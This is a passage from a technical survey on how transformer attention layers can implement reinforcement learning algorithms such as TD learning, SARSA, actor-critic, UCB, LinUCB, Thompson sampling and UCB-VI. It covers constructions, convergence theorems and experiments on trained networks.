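They found that the correct signs in the value update appeared only after attention had become fairly concentrated on matching positions, which bears on the theory's concentration condition. These tasks would rarely satisfy that condition at the constructed weights. With four features between −1 and 1, a state's score with itself averages only 4/3, while ten equally common states would need a score gap of more than 5. Training can make up some of the difference by enlarging the attention weights, and attention did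 become more concentrated during training.

### Minimisers are not unique

Both papers describe the TD weights as one of the global minimisers, and others are easy to find. The proof in the linear setting requires only that the error shrink geometrically with depth and that the gradient grow more slowly than the error shrinks. TD with half the step size meets both conditions. So does the residual gradient method with a small enough step size, because it converges to the same true values when the transition probabilities are exact.

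The restrictions on the weights also exclude some useless minimisers. If all weights in the linear network were free, as in the three-layer experiment, the all-zero network would have a loss of zero at any depth. Its output is always 0, and changing either $P$ or $Q$ alone has no effect while the other is zero, so its gradient is zero. A low value of $J$ therefore doesn't guarantee good value estimates.

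A proof that some weights are a resting point does not establish that training ends there. Training could move away from them after a small disturbance, or settle at a different resting point before reaching them. Liang and Lai's convergence proof covers only SARSA, so the evidence that training reaches the TD weights from a random start is still experimental.

### Why not the residual gradient?

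The linear networks could have learned the residual gradient method, whose weights differ from TD's only in one row of blocks in $Q$. They couldn't have learned TD($\lambda$) or average-reward TD, because training couldn't change the mask or add an attention head.

The networks learn TD weights even without a TD training target, so the form of the target does not explain those weights. To test whether the networks had copied the algorithm that trained them, Wang, Chandra and Zhang replaced the TD target with a Monte Carlo return, which they obtained by running each task for 200 further steps. Over 20 runs of 20,000 tasks each, the 30-layer networks ended with the same TD weights, and even the leftover noise looked similar.

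Wang, Blaser and colleagues point out that researchers have long found TD superior to the simple residual gradient method. Speed is probably why both researchers and training favor TD. In the earlier two-state example, the true values are 0.67 for A and 1.33 for B. Three layers of TD with $C = 2I$ give 0.5 and 1.25, while three layers of the residual gradient method, with close to its best fixed step size, give −0.02 and 0.99. Training that rewards accurate estimates after three layers should therefore strongly favor TD.

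In the same two-state loop with a discount of 0.9, 30 layers of TD reduce the slowest-shrinking part of the error to about 4% of its original size, while 30 layers of the residual gradient method still leave at least 84%.

The residual gradient method has a second disadvantage when the record contains sampled transitions. It minimises the squared TD error, part of which comes from randomness in which state comes next. The method can reduce that part by pulling the values of the possible next states together, which biases the estimates even with unlimited data. This bias could have contributed to the result on Boyan's chain, where transitions are random. It can't have affected the 30-layer experiment, whose training prompts contained exact transition probabilities, so speed is the better general explanation.

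Researchers could test this explanation with little compute by starting a three-layer network at the residual gradient weights and continuing the usual training. If the weights moved to the TD weights, accuracy at limited depth would be enough to explain why training prefers TD. If they stayed where they were, the original results would depend on where training began.

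## Attention layers that improve a policy: SARSA and actor-critic

To earn more reward, an agent has to improve its policy as well as evaluate it. State values can guide its choice of actions only if it knows where each action leads, but Q-values let it compare actions directly. SARSA, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, uses TD errors to estimate the Q-values of the current policy. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, so a change in the estimates can also change the policy.

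Liang and Lai constructed weights that let a single layer of linear attention perform one SARSA update. They did the same for actor-critic, which adjusts a policy's parameters. They then trained networks to see whether they would learn these weights.

### One SARSA update in one layer

Let $\phi_i$ be the features of the state $S_i$ together with the action $A_i$, so that the estimated Q-value is $w^\top \phi_i$. SARSA over a record of $n$ transitions computes

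$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \delta_i\,\phi_i, \qquad \delta_i = R_{i+1} + \gamma\,w^\top\phi_{i+1} - w^\top\phi_i .$$

This is the batch TD formula with state–action pairs in place of states. In the linear construction for policy evaluation, $w$ appears nowhere in the input, but here the prompt includes it:

$$Z = \begin{bmatrix} \phi_0 & \cdots & \phi_{n-1} & 0 \\ \gamma\phi_1 & \cdots & \gamma\phi_n & 0 \\ R_1 & \cdots & R_n & 0 \\ 0 & \cdots & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & \cdots & 0 & w \end{bmatrix}.$$

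The layer writes the new $w$ into the last column. One block of the query-key matrix $Q$ and one block of the value matrix $P$ do all the work:

$$Q_{\text{block}} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & -I \\ 0 & I \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad P_{\text{block}} = \begin{bmatrix} \alpha I & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the block of $Q$ by the last column's entries, $(1, w)$, gives $(-w, w, 1)$. The inner product of this vector with a transition's column is $-w^\top\phi_i + \gamma w^\top\phi_{i+1} + R_{i+1}$, so the attention score is the TD error. The block of $P$ selects $\phi_i$ and multiplies it by the step size. The layer multiplies this scaled vector by the TD error and averages over the record, and the residual connection adds this average to $w$.

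Suppose the record holds one transition between two state–action pairs with estimated values of 2 and 3. The features are one-hot, the reward is 1, the discount is 0.9 and the step size is 0.2. The attention score is $-2 + 2.7 + 1 = 1.7$, and the layer raises the first estimate by $0.2 \times 1.7$ to 2.34. A one-layer network for policy evaluation can't bootstrap like this, because its estimates start at zero.

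The last column could also attend to itself, which would add a term cubic in $w$ that SARSA doesn't have. The construction sets the blocks that would produce that term to zero. Most of the remaining weights can't affect the output. Multiplying $Q$ by any nonzero number and dividing $P$ by the same number also leaves the output unchanged, so many different weights produce the same update.

### Moving policy improvement into the network

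The SARSA layer only evaluates the policy, while an outside program chooses the actions. The program reads $w$, computes the Q-values for the current state and takes the action with the highest one, except that 10% of the time it explores at random. The policy improves because the program acts on the layer's new estimates.

Actor-critic gives the layer more to do. The critic has parameters $w$ for state values, and the actor has separate parameters $u$ for the policy, $\pi_u(a \mid s) \propto \exp(u^\top \phi_\pi(s,a))$. The two updates are

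$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_i \delta_i\,\phi_V(S_i), \qquad u \leftarrow u + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i \gamma^i \delta_i\, g_i,$$

$$g_i = \phi_\pi(S_i,A_i) - \sum_b \pi_u(b \mid S_i)\,\phi_\pi(S_i,b).$$

Moving $u$ along $g_i$ makes the chosen action more likely. With two equally likely actions and one-hot features, $g_i$ is $(0.5, -0.5)$. A TD error of 1.7 and a step size of 0.2 then change the two entries of $u$ by $+0.17$ and $-0.17$, which raises the chosen action's probability from 50% to 58%. Both updates use the same TD errors, so one attention head can make them together.

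However, the prompt supplies $g_i$, so the layer doesn't compute it. Liang and Lai also tried replacing $g_i$ with the features of the chosen action alone, but computing $g_i$ requires the features of every available action. The trained network's average return on new tasks then levelled off at about 0.31, against 0.39 for the exact algorithm, and increasing the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 15,000 barely helped. The network still learned the critic's update exactly, but it made much smaller changes to the policy.

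In *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control*, the network itself compares actions. Q-learning uses the highest value among the available next actions instead of the value of the next action taken, so it can learn about a better policy than the one that produced the record. The prompt lists all of these actions, and a softmax layer averages their estimated values, weighting each value $q$ in proportion to $e^{q/\tau}$. As the temperature $\tau$ falls, this average approaches the highest value.

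After training on 46.4 million tasks, the network's best action almost always matched Q-learning's. Lower temperatures make the choice of action sharper but harder to learn. Near the solution, halving an already low temperature multiplies the worst-case number of training steps by about 32. A program outside the network still selects the agent's actions.

### Learning from a teacher's updates

For each training task, Liang and Lai drew a random environment, random features and a random starting $w$. The agent acted for 20 steps, and the ordinary SARSA formula (the "teacher") computed a new $w$ from the record of those steps. The transformer received the same record and the old $w$, and training reduced the squared distance between its output and the teacher's $w$. The teacher's $w$ then controlled the agent for the next 20 steps. Each task provided 49 such updates.

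The two working blocks contain 5,329 weights, only 109 of which are nonzero in the construction. Both blocks started training at small random values. The two blocks that let the last column attend to itself started at zero and stayed there, because neither receives an update while the other is zero. The experiments therefore don't show that training would remove the cubic term if it were present at the start.

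Liang and Lai proved that if training starts close enough to the family of SARSA weights, it converges to a member of that family and the loss falls exponentially. They proved a matching result for actor-critic. The theorems describe idealised training, with infinitely small steps and exact averages over tasks, and assume bounded features, rewards and parameters. They also require variety in the training tasks, which Liang and Lai checked for SARSA by simulation:

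- The vector $w$ in the prompt must vary in every direction across tasks. Starting every task at $w = 0$ would reduce this variety. The measured variation in the weakest direction was 0.154, and any positive number is enough.
- The features and the visited state–action pairs must vary too, which random exploration encourages. The estimate was 0.043, again with zero as the threshold. This condition has to hold for every possible $w$, and the check covered 18 of them.
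- The updates must stay informative. Once SARSA has nearly converged, its average update vanishes, so many short tasks are better than a few long ones. The estimate was 0.0039, also above the threshold of zero.
- Errors in the two blocks must not cancel out, or a wrong pair could give the right output. The measure of cancellation was 0.885, and it must be below 1.

The theorem guarantees convergence only in a tiny region around the SARSA family. With these estimates and the largest features and rewards possible in the experiments, the region extends a distance of less than 0.00002 from the family, measured across all 5,329 weights. The random starting weights were typically more than 4 away, so the theorem can't explain why training succeeded from them. The evidence that training succeeds from such starts is experimental.

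### Results on new tasks

The random tasks had nine states, four actions and a discount of 0.5. With that discount, a reward delayed by five steps counts for 3% of its value, so the tasks required little planning ahead. Liang and Lai used cosine similarity to compare the learned blocks with the construction. This measure is 1 when two blocks match up to scale. They also measured returns on 100 unseen tasks, after 100 updates for SARSA and 3,000 for actor-critic.

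| Training tasks | Similarity of SARSA's $Q$ block | Similarity of SARSA's $P$ block | SARSA return | Actor-critic return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.411 | 0.856 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.980 | 0.964 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 5,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Teacher | – | – | 0.42 | 0.39 |

Similar weights did not guarantee similar returns. After 500 tasks, the actor-critic blocks had cosine similarities of 0.973 and 0.988, but the network earned less than half as much as the teacher. Cosine similarity doesn't measure the size of the weights, so it can't show whether the step size is wrong, and small errors can also build up over 3,000 updates.

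Both the networks and their teachers fell short of the best possible policy. For SARSA, slow or noisy learning is a more plausible cause than the limits of linear value estimates, to which Liang and Lai attribute the shortfall. Those limits seem unlikely to matter here because, with 36 random features for 36 state–action pairs, a linear estimate can almost always match any set of Q-values exactly.

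They then gave the frozen SARSA network a three-by-three grid with a cliff in the centre. After 100 updates, its policy reached the goal in 4.56 steps on average, the same as the teacher's. The best policy needs 4.50, and random movement takes 52.84. This confirms that the learned weights are accurate but shows little else, because the SARSA formula is the same in every environment, and a network that has learned it should work in any task with the same number of features.

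Recovery took longer in MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill. Both similarities were about 0.90 after 5,000 tasks, and they reached 1.000 and 0.997 after 10,000. MountainCar's states are continuous, so the result doesn't depend on having a small set of states.

Softmax attention did much worse. With one or two heads, it earned 0.11 to 0.14 after 5,000 tasks, against 0.403 for the teacher in that experiment. The construction uses TD errors as attention scores, and these can be negative, while softmax weights can't. Two heads with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero, reached 0.402. One head can handle the positive TD errors and the other the negative ones. The construction of Xie and colleagues avoids the problem with softmax by keeping the TD errors in the value vectors.

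### An update rule for an outside policy

In Liang and Lai's tests, each forward pass made one update to $w$. An outside program used the new $w$ to act for 20 steps, then built a fresh prompt from $w$ and those 20 transitions, so the context never grew. After 100 updates the agent had taken 2,000 steps, but the network received only the latest 20 transitions, and $w$ carried everything learned before them.

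The vector $w$ therefore serves as a recurrent network's hidden state, except that the researchers chose its format and meaning. Passing it from output to input also lets a one-layer network make any number of successive updates, so depth no longer limits them. This does not show whether a transformer given only a record of experience would keep such a vector in its activations.

This arrangement resembles older work on learned update rules. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), a network learns how to update a separate agent, and training adjusts the rule according to how well agents do over their lifetimes. The agent also outputs a prediction vector with no set meaning, so the rule must learn a use for it, such as estimating values. *GREMLIN* (2026) likewise freezes a learned rule and uses it to train new agents for 4 million interactions each.

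If a rule trained in that way relied on TD errors, that would be evidence that TD errors are useful for learning. Liang and Lai's training can't provide this evidence because the teacher supplied the updates. Still, the softmax networks failed to copy the same teacher, so copying isn't automatic.

### Networks that must choose the action

A network that outputs actions gets no $w$ in its prompt. It has to build any estimates it needs from the record, compare the actions and decide when to explore. Algorithm distillation trains such networks. According to *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (2025), the training records have to span several episodes for in-context learning to appear.

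Algorithm distillation also trains a network to copy a teacher, but each target is only a single action. That reveals much less about the teacher than the list of 36 numbers in each of Liang and Lai's SARSA targets, so finding SARSA inside a distilled network would be more informative than finding it in theirs.

For bandits, one layer can go straight from the record to a choice. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement*, trained on a teacher that gives each arm a score based on its total reward and its number of pulls. In the simplest version, after $t$ pulls the score of arm $a$ is

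$$\frac{c}{t}\sum_{s:\,A_s = a} (R_s - b),$$

where $c$ and $b$ are constants and $R_s$ is the reward from pull $s$. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, mixed with a fixed amount of random exploration. Linear attention can compute the scores by using $R_s - b$ as the attention score for each pull and a marker for the arm as the value vector. The record grows with every pull, and no outside program has to keep a parameter vector.

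This method adjusts a policy without estimating each arm's average reward. Suppose one arm has given a total reward of 4.5 over six pulls and another 1.8 over two, with $b = 0.5$. Subtracting $b$ for each pull leaves 1.5 and 0.8, so the layer favours the first arm, although the second has the higher average. Yu and colleagues proved that, with sufficiently varied training data, the weights with the lowest loss reproduce the teacher's probabilities for every possible record. The theorem doesn't establish that gradient training reaches those weights.

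One layer is enough here because bandits have no next state. With several states, depth again limits how many successive updates a forward pass can make, so reproducing the 100 updates of Liang and Lai's SARSA agents in a single pass would take about 100 layers.

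## Exploration by confidence bounds and Thompson sampling, and planning by value iteration

The agents of Liang and Lai and of Yu and colleagues explored by taking random actions a fixed share of the time, regardless of how much data they had. Better methods explore where data is scarce. Lin and colleagues constructed transformers for three such methods. LinUCB adds an uncertainty bonus to each action's estimated reward, Thompson sampling chooses actions by sampling from a posterior, and UCB-VI combines bonuses with planning over several steps.

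### Why averages are not enough

Researchers judge exploration in bandits by regret, the reward an agent loses by not pulling the best arm every time:

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{A_t}),$$

where $\mu_a$ is the average payoff of arm $a$ and $\mu^*$ is the highest of these averages. An agent that keeps pulling an arm 0.1 worse than the best has a regret of 20 after 200 pulls, and the total grows in proportion to $T$. Good exploration methods have regret that grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, so the loss per pull shrinks towards zero.

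Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 on 60% of pulls and the other on 50%. An agent tries each arm once, then always pulls the one with the higher average reward. In 20% of runs, the better arm gives no reward on its only pull and the worse arm gives one. The agent then pulls the worse arm forever, because that arm's average stays above 0 while the better arm's stays at 0.

To avoid this, an agent has to track how much evidence supports each average. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) describes what the standard rules require. Choosing the arm with the best average, with occasional random pulls, requires only the averages. An upper confidence bound (UCB) also requires a term that depends on the number of pulls, and Thompson sampling requires the mean and covariance of the posterior. A network that keeps only averages therefore can't be running UCB or Thompson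 sampling.

In their bandit experiments with rewards of 0 or 1, Lin and colleagues used a simple UCB rule, which pulls the arm with the highest

$$\hat\mu_a + \sqrt{1/N_a}.$$

Here $\hat\mu_a$ is the arm's average reward so far and $N_a$ is its number of pulls. The table applies the rule to a record of 12 pulls. The last row gives the choice probabilities of Thompson sampling with a uniform prior on each arm's probability of reward.

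| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls | 10 | 2 |
| Rewards | 6 | 1 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Bonus | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Upper confidence bound | 0.92 | 1.21 |
| Thompson sampling's choice probability | 62% | 38% |

An agent that picks the arm with the higher average pulls A, UCB pulls B, and Thompson sampling pulls B 38% of the time. If B now fails, its average drops to 0.333 and its bonus to 0.577. Its bound is then 0.911, just below A's 0.916, so UCB pulls A next. A failure on A would lower its bound to 0.847, and UCB would pull B again.

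### LinUCB: regression and a width

In a linear bandit, each action has a list of $d$ features $x$, and its expected reward is $w^\top x$ for some unknown $w$. Pulling one action therefore reveals something about similar ones. LinUCB estimates $w$ by ridge regression, which fits the past rewards while penalising large coefficients, and gives each action the score

$$x^\top \hat w + \alpha\sqrt{x^\top G^{-1}x}, \qquad G = \lambda I + \sum_j x_j x_j^\top .$$

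The sum runs over past pulls, $\lambda$ sets the penalty, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The square root is the width of the action's confidence interval. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the agent has pulled the action $(1,0)$ three times. The width for that action is then 0.5, while the width for the untried action $(0,1)$ is still 1. The action $(0.6, 0.8)$ is also untried, but its width is only 0.85 because it shares a feature with the first. With one-hot features, pulling one action doesn't change the width for any other, and the width becomes $\sqrt{1/(N_a+\lambda)}$, which is almost the bonus in the table.

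The transformer has two tokens for each pull. One lists the available actions and leaves room for working, and the other holds the chosen action's features and its reward. The computation takes place in the token for the current decision, in three stages:

1. The first group of layers estimates $w$. Attention compares the current estimate with every past pull, so that the attention score is the prediction error $x_j^\top w - R_j$, and the value vector is $x_j$ times a negative step size. Summing over the record gives one step of gradient descent.
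2. The second group finds $G^{-1}x$ for every available action at once. This is also the solution of a least-squares problem, so the same kind of layer can compute it.
3. Two more layers take the inner products, approximate the square root with short straight segments, and add the estimate and the bonus.

The first stage works much like Liang and Lai's SARSA layer. Because Lin and colleagues use ReLU attention, positive and negative errors need separate heads, and a third head applies the penalty. A fourth head and the feed-forward network add momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next and turns gradient descent into the faster accelerated gradient descent.

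The speed matters because an agent that concentrates on good actions leaves some directions of $G$ almost unexplored, and gradient descent converges slowly along them. The number of layers needed grows roughly in proportion to $T$ for plain gradient descent and to $\sqrt T$ for the accelerated version. For 200 pulls, the formulas in the proof give about 17,000 layers for the plain version and 980 for the accelerated one, assuming $\lambda = 1$, features and coefficients of norm at most 1, noise no larger than 1 and an error of at most 0.01 in $\hat w$. The second stage then needs several hundred more.

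In the final step, the network picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{u/\tau}$, where $u$ is the action's score and $\tau$ is a small temperature. With the scores in the table and $\tau = 0.1$, it would pull B 95% of the time. The choice is soft because the theory of pretraining depends on log-probabilities, and strict LinUCB gives every action except the highest-scoring one a probability of zero, whose logarithm is infinite.

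### Thompson sampling without a draw

For Thompson sampling, Lin and colleagues assumed a Gaussian prior on $w$ and Gaussian noise, which make the posterior Gaussian too. Its mean $\mu$ is again a ridge estimate, and its covariance is $rG^{-1}$, where $r$ is the variance of the noise and the penalty in $G$ is now $r$ divided by the prior variance. A random draw from this posterior has the form

$$\tilde w = \mu + \sqrt r\, G^{-1/2} z,$$

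where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise.

The usual algorithm makes such a draw. The transformer instead computes the probability that each action would be best under that draw, and randomness enters only when the agent samples an action from these probabilities. With two actions, the probability depends only on the gap between their expected rewards divided by the standard deviation of that gap. With more actions, the uncertainties overlap in complicated ways, and the construction describes them with the vector $G^{-1/2}x$ for each action.

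That requires the square root of a matrix. The layers first find $\mu$ by accelerated gradient descent. They then approximate $G^{1/2}x$ by replacing the square root with a ratio of polynomials (a Padé approximation), and solve another least-squares problem to turn $G^{1/2}x$ into $G^{-1/2}x$. A feed-forward network converts the results into log-probabilities.

The last step is the weak one because Lin and colleagues assumed that a feed-forward network of some finite size can do this conversion accurately, and did not work out how large it must be. They also assumed that no two actions are too similar. The construction therefore reduces Thompson sampling to a function that a large enough network could presumably learn, but that function still includes the hardest part of the calculation.

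### UCB-VI: bonuses that travel backwards

In a task with several steps, an agent may have to pass through familiar states to reach an unfamiliar one. UCB-VI handles this by planning with optimistic values. From the record, it estimates the average reward $\hat r$ and the transition frequencies $\hat P$, and adds a bonus $b$ that shrinks as an action's visit count grows. For episodes of $H$ steps, it then works backwards from the last step:

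$$Q_h(s,a) = \min\Big\{H-h+1,\;\; \hat r(s,a) + b(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q_{h+1}(s',a')\Big\}.$$

Rewards are at most 1, so the cap $H-h+1$ is the most the agent could still earn.

Suppose an episode has two choices. Going left leads to state X and going right to state Y, with no reward yet. In either state, the agent then picks one of two actions, which pays 0 or 1. The record holds ten episodes:

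- Eight went through X, where the agent tried each action four times, with average rewards of 0.5 and 0.25.
- Two went through Y, where the agent took the same action both times and got nothing.

With a bonus of $0.5/\sqrt N$, which is simpler than the one UCB-VI uses, the best action in X is worth $0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75$. Y has an untried action, which gets the maximum value of 1. Adding the bonuses for the first choice gives 0.93 for left and 1.35 for right, so the agent goes right and then takes the untried action. A learner that applied the same bonus only to the average returns of the first choice would value left at 0.55 and right at 0.35, so it would go left. Giving a trained network a record like this one could therefore show whether it plans its exploration.

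The transformer for UCB-VI has $2H + 8$ layers, so each extra step in the episode adds two layers. The number of layers doesn't depend on the number of episodes, because only the backward pass has to go step by step. This construction reproduces a soft version of UCB-VI exactly, whereas the other two approximate their algorithms with arbitrarily small error.

However, it needs a great many heads. Their number grows in proportion to $HS^2A$, the number of possible combinations of step, state, action and next state for $H$ steps, $S$ states and $A$ actions. For Dark Room, with 81 cells, five actions and 20 steps, 48 layers would be enough, but $HS^2A$ is about 656,000.

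The table summarises the three constructions. It leaves out constants and most logarithms, and the regret column assumes unlimited pretraining data. $K$ is the number of episodes.

| Algorithm | Layers | Heads per layer | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | $\sqrt T$ | At most $4A$ | $d\sqrt T$ |
| Thompson sampling | $\sqrt T$ | $A\,T^{1/4}$ | $d\sqrt T$ |
| UCB-VI | $2H+8$ | $HS^2A$ | $H^2\sqrt{SAK} + H^3S^2A$ |

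### A general recipe

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) gives a single construction that covers all three algorithms and many others. It describes a learner by its internal state, a rule for updating that state, and a rule for choosing actions. For UCB, the state is each arm's pull count and total reward.

Each turn has a summary token. Three attention heads copy the latest observation, the last action and the previous summary into it, and a feed-forward network computes the new state. Each layer makes one more summary correct, starting with the first, so the same block has to repeat once per turn, or 200 times for 200 pulls. This is in effect a recurrent network that runs one time step per layer.

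The recipe uses ordinary softmax attention, an advantage over the ReLU constructions. But the feed-forward network does all the learning, and the theorem sets no limit on its size. For UCB-VI, the network would have to do a complete round of planning. The recipe is also wasteful for UCB, whose counts and totals are sums that attention can compute in one layer.

Simple attention patterns can also record a cruder form of uncertainty. *Transformers in the Dark* (2026) constructs a network that searches an unknown tree of states and stores a flag for whether it has already selected a state. Attention adds up marks of +1 and −1 on the separators between tokens, and the total distinguishes selected states from those that the environment only listed. Such a flag can direct a search towards new states, but unlike a count, it doesn't record how many times an arm was pulled.

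### What imitation guarantees

All these constructions leave open what pretraining produces. Lin and colleagues' imitation theorem addresses this for networks trained to predict an expert's actions. Let $n$ be the number of training records. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the total reward of the trained network differs from that of the averaged expert by at most

$$c\,T^2\sqrt{\mathcal R}\,\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(\mathcal N T/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\Big),$$

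where $c$ is a constant, $\mathcal N$ measures how large the class of possible networks is, and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the best network in that class is from the averaged expert.

The averaged expert takes each action with the probability that the real expert would take it, given only the record so far. For example, suppose the training tasks draw each arm's chance of paying uniformly, and the label is always the better arm. Given the 12-pull record in the first table, B is the better arm with probability 38%, so the best prediction gives B 38%, as Thompson sampling does. If the labels come from UCB instead, the best prediction for the same record is always B.

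The ratio $\mathcal R$ measures the mismatch between the averaged expert and the algorithm that collected the records:

$$\mathcal R = \mathbb E\Big[\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\text{averaged expert's probability of } A_t}{\text{collector's probability of } A_t}\Big],$$

with the average taken over records that the averaged expert would produce. In algorithm distillation the two are the same and the ratio is 1. It can grow exponentially otherwise. If the expert always has one definite choice and the collector picks among five arms at random, every step multiplies the ratio by 5, and after ten steps it is about 9.8 million. Keeping the first part of the bound constant would then take 9.8 million times as many records. The remedy is cheap, since letting the expert collect half of the records keeps the ratio at or below 2.

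Lin and colleagues tested this on five-armed bandits by varying the share of records that came from Thompson sampling. A smaller share led to higher regret, consistent with the theorem. But even a network trained only on random pulls imitated Thompson sampling well for about the first 30 steps, although the worst-case ratio is already extremely large in that period.

The bound is very loose even without any mismatch. For LinUCB, reducing the pretraining error to $\sqrt T$ takes on the order of $T^{6.5}d^2A^3$ records, ignoring constants and logarithms. With $T=200$ pulls, $d=5$ features and $A=10$ actions, that is about $2\times10^{19}$ records. In the experiment with these settings, the transformer came close to LinUCB and had lower regret than Thompson sampling after pretraining on only 100,000 records.

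On five-armed bandits, a transformer trained on UCB's choices had regret indistinguishable from UCB's. Another, trained with the best arm as the label, had regret close to that of Thompson sampling, which did worse than UCB on these bandits. So the labels determined which algorithm the network resembled, as the theorem predicts.

The theorem holds for any class of programs that contains a good enough imitation, including an enormous lookup table, so it isn't specific to transformers. It assumes that training finds the program in the class that best fits the data. It therefore constrains the network's choices on records like those in training, but not how the network computes those choices. In early experiments, Lin and colleagues found that their networks generalised poorly to different reward distributions and longer runs, and they left open which algorithm the networks had learned.

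### Looking for counts and bonuses in trained networks

Wang, Chandra and Zhang object that the constructed weights are too complicated and that nobody has shown training can find them. Lin and colleagues' own experiments seem to support this objection. Their trained network had eight layers, four heads per layer and a residual stream of 32 numbers. For ten actions with five features each, the LinUCB construction uses 40 heads and hundreds of layers, and just listing the available actions takes 50 numbers. The trained network therefore matched LinUCB closely without following the construction as written. TD weights are much simpler, and they did emerge in training.

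The objection applies less to UCB on ordinary bandits, which needs no regression. If each past pull carries a marker for its arm, a head that attends equally to all past pulls outputs each arm's share of them. A second head can output each arm's total reward divided by the total number of pulls. A feed-forward network could then approximate the averages, the bonuses and their sum, so a shallow transformer would be enough.

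However, UCB needs counts, and softmax attention supplies fractions. The record in the first table has 10 pulls of A and 2 of B, and UCB chooses B. With 1,000 pulls of A and 200 of B, the fractions and averages are the same, but the bounds are 0.63 for A and 0.57 for B, so UCB chooses A. The network therefore also needs the record's length, which it presumably gets from its position information. If it learned to do this only for the lengths seen in training, its uncertainty estimates would be wrong in longer runs. That could explain the poor results there, though nobody has tested it.

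The behaviour of trained networks gives some evidence that they track uncertainty. Lee and colleagues gave their decision-pretrained transformer fixed records of random pulls from five-armed bandits and asked for the best arm. Choosing the highest average often fails here, because an arm with few pulls can look good by luck. The transformer made this mistake less often, so its choices must have depended on more than the averages. Uncertainty should count against an arm here, since the agent can't gather more data. For the record in the first table, subtracting the bonuses instead of adding them favours A, 0.28 to −0.21. The same network explored well when it chose its own pulls. Predicting the best arm would explain both results, whereas a fixed preference for uncertain arms would not.

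Such results can't show what the network computes, and Chen and colleagues found that a model can closely match Thompson sampling's performance while choosing actions with different probabilities. Evidence from inside small bandit transformers is scarce. The most direct comes from Wu and colleagues, who trained a transformer to imitate UCB on bandits with rewards of 0 or 1. They could reconstruct UCB's counts and totals much more accurately from the trained network than from one with random weights. The trained network's imitation also degraded less on longer runs than that of a network trained on Q-learning, which is consistent with the idea that sums are easier to extend than values computed from earlier values.

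This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Wu and colleagues appear to have trained the network on UCB's internal state as well as its actions. They also acknowledge that probes do not identify a unique algorithm.

Their experiments with rewards are more informative, because those networks received neither an expert's actions nor its internal state. In each task, the agent has to guess a hidden target, and it can first give up some reward to get noisy clues. A full planner considers how one clue might change which clue to request next. A simpler rule, the knowledge gradient, considers only how much the next clue would improve the guess. Wu and colleagues searched for records on which these strategies lead to different choices and compared the networks' choices on them. Networks trained on the final result behaved most like the planner, and those trained on immediate progress behaved most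 like the knowledge gradient.

Wu and colleagues could decode the posterior over targets about equally well from both kinds of network. The reward therefore seems to have had more effect on how the networks chose what to find out than on how they tracked what they knew. But the prompt in these tasks lists the reliability of every clue, so the networks didn't have to learn payoffs by trial and error, as they would in a bandit task.

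Activation patching could test the UCB account directly. Researchers could replace the activations that encode B's pull count in the first table's record with those from a record in which B had 20 pulls and the same average. If the network computes a bonus from the count, B's bound should fall from 1.21 to 0.72 and the choice should switch to A. If the choice stays the same, the network probably encodes the count without using it in the decision.

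## Whether trained transformers update a Bayesian posterior

A transformer trained to predict the best action should behave like Thompson sampling, because predicting posterior probabilities minimizes its training loss. Lee and colleagues proved this under ideal conditions, and Chen and colleagues later tested how well the result describes real networks.

### From best-action labels to a posterior

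In decision pretraining, the network sees a record $D$ and outputs a probability $M(a \mid D)$ for each action. The loss is $-\log M(a^* \mid D)$, where $a^*$ is the best action in the task that produced the record. Many tasks could have produced the same record, so the average loss for that record is

$$-\sum_a P(a^* = a \mid D)\,\log M(a \mid D).$$

The average log loss is lowest when $M(a \mid D) = P(a^* = a \mid D)$. Suppose arm A is best in 70% of the tasks that could have produced a record, and B is best in the other 30%. Giving A a probability of 70% leads to an average loss of 0.61, while giving it 99% leads to 1.39.

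Thompson sampling also picks A 70% of the time, so sampling an action from the network's output gives the same behaviour, although the network never samples a task. Like the imitation theorem, this result concerns only the output.

The theory also predicts that the method used to collect the training records should not matter, because its choices carry no information about the task beyond what the earlier rewards gave. Lee and colleagues tested this on linear bandits, with records from a version of Thompson sampling that ignored the arms' features. The trained network still explored almost as well as LinUCB, which uses those features.

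The proof relies on several idealisations:

- The network has to output the right probabilities for every record, which in general takes unlimited data and a large enough network. With finite data, the imitation theorem of Lin and colleagues limits only the average gap from Thompson sampling, over records that Thompson sampling would itself produce.
- Training has to cover every record and state that could come up later.
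- The method that collected the records may react to past rewards but can't know the task. If an expert pulls the better of two arms 80% of the time, a pull of A makes A 80% likely to be the better arm before anyone looks at the reward.
- In tasks with several steps, the network has to stick to one guess about the task for a whole episode.

When Lee and colleagues broke the third condition by mixing expert pulls into the training records, the network behaved more like a rule that penalises arms with few pulls. A posterior should also penalise these arms, since an expert probably had a reason to avoid them.

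To see why the last condition matters, suppose an agent is in a corridor and the goal is equally likely to be four steps to the left or four steps to the right. Posterior sampling picks a side and reaches that end in four steps. A network that samples each move independently turns back half the time and needs 16 steps on average to reach either end. In the proof, the network avoids this because it also receives its own earlier moves in the episode, labelled as best actions, so a first step to the left commits it to going left. The networks in the experiments did not receive this input.

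### Two tests of a posterior sampler

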